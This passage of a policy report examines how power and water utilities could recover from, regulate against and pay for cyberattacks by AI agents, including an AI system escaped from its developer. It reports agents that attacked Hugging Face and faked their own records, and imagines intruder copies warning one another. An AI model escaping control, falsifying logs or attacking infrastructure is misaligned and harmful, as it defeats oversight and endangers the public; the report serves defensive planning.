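Backups can contain the intruder too. Attackers were inside the network of the large Polish heat plant for about nine months, so a copy from the month before the attack would have been no safer than the original. A trusted copy has to predate the break-in or come directly from the manufacturer. Engineers can check a file by comparing its digital fingerprint with one the manufacturer published. For a controller's program, which the manufacturer never saw, they need an offline copy and printed drawings.

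Staff should first rebuild the computers that manage accounts and passwords, on a new network that has never been connected to the old one. They should then rebuild the engineers' workstations, followed by the controllers those workstations program, because a compromised workstation can compromise a clean controller again. Staff must replace all passwords at the same time, working from the clean machines, since an intruder who still controls one administrator account can use it to get back into the rebuilt systems.

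Relays and controllers are hard to inspect. The Information Trust Institute notes that grid devices don't yet support forensics, the extraction of evidence about an intrusion, and are difficult to remove from a working grid for examination. A team led by the research institute SRI International designed a port through which investigators could read a device's memory without removing it. Until devices have something similar, replacing a suspect relay may be quicker than proving it clean, so utilities should stock spare relays and remote terminal units as well as transformers.

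### When has the intruder gone?

Waiting for signs of an intruder works only if the intruder is active. If staff think there is a 50 percent chance that one remains, and an active intruder would set off an alarm on 10 percent of days, then 30 days without an alarm lower that chance to about 4 percent. If a dormant intruder would set off an alarm on only 1 percent of days, the same 30 days lower it only to about 43 percent. Volt Typhoon's years of hidden access suggest that a dormant intruder is a realistic possibility.

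The decision should therefore rest mainly on what staff have rebuilt and on how much harm a mistake could do. A reasonable standard is that every vital device has new hardware, software reinstalled from a trusted copy, or protection that a false command can't defeat. The company can then reopen its links one at a time, starting with the most important, and watch each for unusual traffic before opening the next.

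Before restoring power, a utility only has to be fairly confident that no copy of an AI intruder controls anything in its own network and that the utility has closed the route the intruder used. It can't know whether copies survive elsewhere, and finding them is a job for the developer or for whoever owns the computers they run on. If the agents run in a developer's data centre, the developer can stop them all and search its records for every system they entered. The records need checking, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had faked some of theirs.

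Copies of the intruder can also warn one another. If one utility removes the intruder on Monday and its neighbour plans to do so on Friday, the copies in the second network have four days to hide or to act. Utilities that share an intruder should isolate their networks at the same time and start removing it afterwards. That takes coordination between companies that may not know they have the same intruder.

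### What exercises have tested

The closest thing to a real test of restoring a grid under attack was RADICS, a programme run until 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider. Researchers built miniature substations on Plum Island, off Long Island, and connected them with live 13,200-volt lines. Over seven exercises, utility volunteers tried to restart this grid while a team of hackers attacked it.

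*Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) describes an exercise in restoring power during a cyberattack. In the scenario, parts of the American grid had been off for a month and the backup batteries were empty. The government ordered one of two fictional utilities to keep a particular building powered no matter what. At first, the utility did this by sending workers to flip switches by hand. Inflatable figures outside the building, driven by electric fans, let everyone see that it had power without using a computer. Later the organisers released a data-wiping program that could have forced the teams to start over.

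The exercises trained people and also exposed weak tools. Tim Yardley, who led the work on the test site, said some tools relied on assumptions that "likely wouldn't hold" in a real emergency, according to the Information Trust Institute's *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*. By the last exercise, in October 2020, utility staff and the National Guard were running the tools themselves. The Department of Energy has continued the training under the name Liberty Eclipse, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

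GridEx, which NERC's information-sharing centre runs every two years, involves far more people. The 2023 exercise had more than 15,000 participants from about 250 organisations and tested how to restore the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. The resulting advice was to find ways to keep voice and data links working, prepare for long disruption of electricity markets, and coordinate better with government. The American Public Power Association counted more than 370 organisations at the November 2025 exercise, whose scenario included drones and military threats. Participants practise making decisions and communicating, but they do not restart real generators.

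Locked Shields, a yearly exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre and held again in 2026, comes closer to live conditions in another way. National teams defend the simulated networks of an invented country, including its power supply, while opponents attack them. The exercise tests whether teams can keep systems running under pressure, but not whether crews, fuel and radios would last through a long blackout.

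Together these exercises cover most parts of the task, but none covers all of it at realistic scale. Plum Island ended with three small utilities, while the United States has about 3,300. The exercises lasted days, but CISA's planning period is weeks to months. T&D World points out that nobody has attempted a black start across several utilities after a cyberattack, without power, phones or the internet. The published accounts describe human attackers, so they don't show how crews would cope with AI agents that run continuously and can attack every island at once. NLR could test part of this on its cyber range by having utility staff restore power while AI agents attack.

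### Who would coordinate the response

During a major cyberattack, American agencies are supposed to work together through the Cyber Unified Coordination Group. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* calls it an informal forum and finds that CISA coordinates the national response but lacks clear power to direct other agencies. An attack on several sectors would probably also damage the digital communications the agencies rely on. CSIS therefore proposes a physical operations centre where people from CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the military, the intelligence agencies and state and local governments would work together.

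Putting people in one room makes sense if phones fail or the intruder might be reading the agencies' messages. But the centre would need its own generators and radio links to the control rooms, or it would be cut off from the people doing the repairs. CSIS's list of members leaves out utilities, which own and operate most of the equipment. It also leaves out the AI developer, which could do more than any agency to stop the intruders if they are its own agents. Both should have seats, although the developer's staff would need limits on what they could see of the grid.

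The law partly settles who gives orders for electricity, which a centre wouldn't do. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, a 2015 law lets the Energy Secretary order emergency measures to protect or restore the grid. The Secretary could tell a utility to power a critical site first, as in the Plum Island scenario, and could probably tell a dozen utilities to isolate themselves at the same hour. The law doesn't cover water or phone companies. CSIS notes that, apart from some regulations, contracts and national emergency powers, nothing obliges private companies to cooperate with the government. An order could also arrive too late, so utilities in one region could agree in advance who may give the signal to isolate and how to send it if the phones are dead.

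## Who has to do the hardening, and who pays?

Private companies, towns and customer-owned cooperatives own most of the American grid, so they have to do most of the hardening, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Americans use about 18 cents' worth of electricity per person per hour, including what offices and factories use, and a utility loses roughly that much in sales when the power fails. GovAI's estimate implies that an outage costs society about $6 per person per hour. Utilities would therefore bear only about 3 percent of the damage as lost sales.

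### Why owners spend too little

Utilities face repair bills and angry politicians after a blackout, but customers can rarely make them pay for the harm. American utilities' terms of service commonly exclude liability for outages unless the company was grossly negligent.

Spending on security is also hard to justify inside a company. Rafael Narezzi, who runs the security firm Centrii, told Batteries International that "its value shows up in an event that does not happen". Richard Horne, who heads Britain's NCSC, said that "for decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap", according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

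Regulators also influence the spending, because they set the rates that fund it. State commissions approve the rates of the investor-owned companies that serve most Americans. They usually let a company recover its reasonable costs, including the wages of an analyst who reads alerts at night, but let it earn a profit only on equipment it buys, such as a one-way gateway. Rates often stay fixed for years between reviews, so money a company saves on security in the meantime becomes profit.

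Some regulators have tried to correct this. Since 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power, has let companies apply to earn a return on some voluntary cybersecurity spending. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, gives network companies some security money that they must return to customers if they don't spend it. Ofgem's method fits the problem better because companies gain nothing by putting off the work.

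Town councils and cooperative boards usually set their own rates, so their difficulty is having few customers to share the cost. If outside monitoring costs $100,000 a year (an invented figure), that is 10 cents per customer for a utility with a million customers and $50 per customer for a town with 2,000.

### The American rules and their gaps

After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the bulk power system mandatory. NERC drafts the standards, and the companies that will have to follow them vote on the drafts. FERC then approves each draft or sends it back. It can order NERC to write a standard on a subject but does not write the text itself.

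The cybersecurity standards are called Critical Infrastructure Protection, or CIP. The newest ones don't require companies to file anything, but companies must keep documents that show auditors how they comply. NERC enforces the standards under FERC's supervision, and FERC can also act alone. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019, NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations.

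About 1,670 companies have to follow the CIP standards. The law excludes equipment used in local distribution, which state commissions oversee with rules that vary widely. The 2015 attack in Ukraine hit three distribution companies, so a similar attack in the United States would mostly hit equipment that the CIP standards don't cover.

Water utilities have no equivalent of CIP. A 2018 law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and write an emergency plan, but it doesn't make them fix what they find. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October.

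CIP sorts control systems into high, medium and low impact by how much harm their failure could do. Most are low impact, the category with the fewest requirements. Two recent standards fill gaps in this scheme.

The first, CIP-015-1, requires companies to watch for unusual traffic inside their control networks. Earlier standards focused on the network boundary, so an intruder who got past it could move around unobserved. Companies must also keep records of suspicious activity and protect them from tampering. The standard covers high-impact systems and those medium-impact systems that outsiders can reach over a network.

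FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved the standard but told NERC to extend it to the systems that control logins and building access, even those outside the protected network. Industry associations objected that this would be costly and produce too many false alarms. FERC answered that they had given no evidence of the cost and that companies could set their own alert thresholds. It also noted that two of the three incidents in NERC's latest annual report were attempts on such outside systems.

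The standard takes effect on 1 October 2028, according to Brooks's *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved*. The consultancy TRC says control centres must comply by then and everyone else has two more years. FERC first ordered the monitoring in January 2023, so some substations will have had almost eight years to install it.

The second standard, CIP-003-11, concerns low-impact sites, which could matter a great deal if someone attacked many of them together. Their owners will have to verify the identity of remote users, protect passwords in transit, and detect malicious traffic. In *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), FERC rejected two individuals' requests for deadlines for responding to an intrusion, leaving the issue to NERC's future work. One of them also wanted a federal task force for small utilities, which FERC ruled out of scope.

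FERC's order took effect on 26 May 2026, but companies have longer to comply. They had three years to meet the previous revision of the same standard, and a similar period would give them until mid-2029.

### What Washington added in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He gave CISA 30 days to help infrastructure operators, including local utilities, get security tools such as the strongest AI models where appropriate. He also asked for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The administration launched it in July as Gold Eagle.

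Under Trump's executive order, AI developers may choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out any licence or permit requirement for new models. Trump had postponed an earlier, broader version after technology executives reportedly objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also provided no new money for utilities. Trump only asked his budget office to look for existing grant programmes that could pay for AI tools that find flaws.

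On 26 August the president declared a national emergency over foreign grid equipment. *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026) covers transformers, relays, inverters, batteries and industrial controllers. It bans new purchases from suppliers controlled by certain foreign governments, but only where the energy secretary finds an unacceptable risk. The secretary can also order owners to isolate or replace equipment they already have, after considering reliability and whether secure replacements exist. The law firm Pillsbury expects the order's practical effect to depend heavily on the rules, which are due by 24 December.

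The emergency order addresses a real danger, a backdoor that a manufacturer or its government could use. It would do less against an AI agent, which could exploit ordinary weaknesses in equipment from any country. The order also leaves out local distribution and provides no money for replacements, so utilities would probably pass the cost on to customers. Even with funding, utilities couldn't replace many large transformers quickly, because the wait for new ones is years long.

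Small utilities get help mainly through assessments and advice. The American Public Power Association, which represents municipal utilities, runs a Cybersecurity Accelerator Program with Department of Energy money. The program assesses a utility's office systems, control systems and policies, then awards a gold, platinum or diamond designation, according to S&P Global (2026). The department also shares threat intelligence with utilities and helps them test grid hardware for weaknesses, McDonnell reports.

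In 2021, Congress set aside $250 million over five years for the cybersecurity of rural and municipal utilities. There are about 2,900 of them, so an equal split would have given each about $17,000 a year, far less than the salary of one security specialist.

### Europe's broader rules

The EU's main cybersecurity law, NIS2, covers electricity transmission and distribution companies and water suppliers. It applies mostly to organisations with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover, which exempts many of the small operators that are least protected. Covered organisations must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Fines can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, and managers can be personally liable. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national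 law, and many missed the deadline.

A separate electricity code, in force since June 2024, covers cyberattacks that could disrupt power flows between countries. Authorities rank companies by how much disruption an attack on each could cause. Companies above one threshold must meet minimum controls, and those above a higher threshold must meet stricter ones. This ranking suits the danger better than a fixed line between transmission and distribution, because a company that controls many small batteries could rank high without owning any power lines. Under the code, national regulators let grid companies recover reasonable costs through network charges, so customers pay.

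Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, puts some of the cost on manufacturers of connected products, including industrial controllers. They must now report flaws that attackers are using, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). From December 2027 they must also normally provide security updates for at least five years, though equipment may stay in a substation for twenty.

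### Britain's Bill and its budget

Britain's existing rules, from 2018, cover large electricity and water companies. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres, firms that manage other companies' IT, critical suppliers and "large load controllers", according to Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*. The last group includes companies that can switch many customers' car chargers or heaters at once. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

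Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026. Even after the Bill becomes law, most duties will depend on further regulations. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance website, doesn't expect the duties to take practical effect until about 2028. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that attackers will be using AI against the country's older infrastructure by 2028.

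The government also promised £154 million for cyber defence in the autumn Budget, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. Of this, £60 million pays for the first phase of a national Cyber Shield that uses AI agents. Another £70 million goes to a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will look for weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy. These programmes can find an exposed controller, but its owner still has to pay to replace it.

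In December the UK government said it would ban infrastructure operators from paying ransoms. A company that can't pay a ransom has more reason to keep good backups. Some participants in a workshop at RUSI, a defence think tank, doubted that the ban would cut attacks much, because most ransomware gangs are opportunists who don't single out Britain, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). The ban would have no effect on an attacker that doesn't want money.

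### What hardening costs and what it protects

Published costs are scarce and cover different things, so the table can only show their rough size.

| Source of the figure | What the money buys | Cost | Sum at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC | New CIP-003-11 controls at one small company | $33,938 | None given |
| Centrii, a security vendor | Better protection for Texas grid batteries | $0.8–2.8 billion | $12–65 billion (Centrii) |
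| UK Budget | National cyber defence, all sectors | £154 million | Almost £15 billion a year (Cabinet Office) |

FERC's figure per company combines $19,000 to put the controls in place with $14,938 of paperwork over three years. If all 1,673 affected companies paid the same, the total would be about $57 million, although large companies would probably spend more. The 2003 blackout cost at least $4 billion, about seventy times that total, so the controls would be worth the money if they could prevent a repeat.

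Centrii's comparison depends on how likely an attack is. Hardening pays off if

r > C / L

where r is the reduction in the chance of an attack, C the cost of hardening and L the loss from an attack. At the middle of Centrii's two ranges, C / L is about 5 percent. Even if the chance of an attack over the batteries' lifetime were only 10 percent, far below Centrii's forecast, and hardening halved it, the spending would still roughly break even for society. The battery owners would pay, however, and most of the benefit would go to other Texans.

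Centrii's loss figures also warrant some caution. It estimates that a British blackout affecting 67 million people would cause £2 to £10 billion in damage, or about £30 to £150 a person. Its estimate for Texas is about $400 to $2,200 a person. Centrii may have assumed a much longer outage in Texas, but a tenfold gap shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

There seems to be no independent estimate of the cost of hardening the whole American grid. If, for illustration, protection against false commands cost an average of $100,000 at each of the country's 55,000 substations, the total would be $5.5 billion, a one-time cost of about $38 per customer. Lloyd's scenario of a $243 billion loss with a 0.5 percent chance each year implies an expected loss of $1.2 billion a year. If the protection halved that loss, it would pay for itself in about nine years. The $100,000 figure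 is invented and Lloyd's probability is doubtful, but hardening would not have to prevent many blackouts to be worth the cost.

### Does any rule name an escaped AI?

The American standards and orders described here don't name an escaped AI as a threat that utilities must plan for, and neither do NIS2 or the EU electricity code. FERC's order on low-impact sites mentions AI only among the emerging risks that NERC intends to study. Trump's June order directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but it doesn't address an AI system that does so without instructions.

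Britain has come closest. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents, and that the government is considering how organisations could report near misses. On 19 October ministers proposed an amendment to the Bill to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen, with detailed rules to come later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

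California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to address catastrophic risks in their safety plans, including those from a model that evades its developer's control. The companies an escaped system might attack have no matching duty to plan for an escape.

This gap matters less for defenses such as a sealed network or a hard-wired thermostat, which work against any attacker. It matters more for planning, because plans made with a state or a gang in mind may not suit an escaped AI. If NERC added an escaped AI to its scenarios, companies would have to test whether their plans still worked. The regulator of American nuclear plants already does something similar by specifying the kinds of attack, including a cyberattack, that the plants must be able to withstand.

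### Mandates or voluntary help?

Supporters of mandates point out that owners would otherwise ignore harm to others. Neighbouring utilities depend on each other's security. For example, intruders got into the smaller Polish heat plant through a wind farm. Volunteers tend to be the better-run utilities, so a voluntary programme can miss those that most need help. A mandate also gives a company a reason to ask its regulator for the money to comply.

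Critics answer that mandates are slow and reward paperwork. In November 2024 NERC had 82 unfinished instructions from FERC. An audit based on documents may confirm that a company has a monitoring procedure without showing that anyone would notice an intruder. A small utility with one IT employee might spend the time it needs for repairs on proving compliance. Voluntary programmes can start quickly. Gold Eagle, for example, launched six weeks after the executive order.

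Much of the disagreement disappears if mandates and advice do different jobs. Mandates suit a few protections that change little from year to year, such as keeping controllers off the internet and giving the largest transformers protection that works without a computer. An inspector can check both on site, with little paperwork. Advice and shared tools suit threats that change every few months. NERC's alerts fall in between, because the more serious ones require companies to report what they have done but don't require them to act. Extending even a short list of mandates to local distribution and water would probably need new laws, and the smallest utilities would need public money to comply.

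### Should AI developers share the cost?

The case for making developers pay is strongest when the attacker is an escaped system. A utility has no influence over how well a developer isolates its tests. A handful of developers can encrypt weights and limit outgoing traffic far more cheaply than 3,300 electric utilities and 50,000 water systems can prepare for an escape. If developers had to pay for the damage, they would have more reason to take those precautions. OpenAI has promised $1 billion for defenders, but that contribution is voluntary.

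The case for charging developers is weaker when people misuse a model. Utilities needed protection from Russian and Chinese hackers before AI agents existed, and Horne blames the expected rise in attacks on weaknesses that owners tolerated for too long. Developers could fairly object to paying for decades of neglect. A levy on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would also raise the price of monitored models, while free open-weight models from abroad might escape it.

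American law already lets victims of an escaped system sue, but they would normally have to prove that the developer was careless. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, they could point to the monitoring software that OpenAI had not switched on. A utility might struggle to get such evidence, or even to show whose agent had attacked it. Under strict liability, which courts apply to some unusually dangerous activities, the victim wouldn't need to prove carelessness. Lawmakers could apply this rule only to damage that a developer's agents do without anyone's instructions, and require developers to keep records that would identify their agents.

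A rule like that works only if the developer can pay. American nuclear operators have to carry insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these cover roughly $16 billion. AI developers could do the same, and insurers would then have a reason to inspect their security. But the blackout that GovAI studied would cost $100 billion, about six times what the nuclear scheme covers, and taxpayers and the people who lost power would bear the rest.
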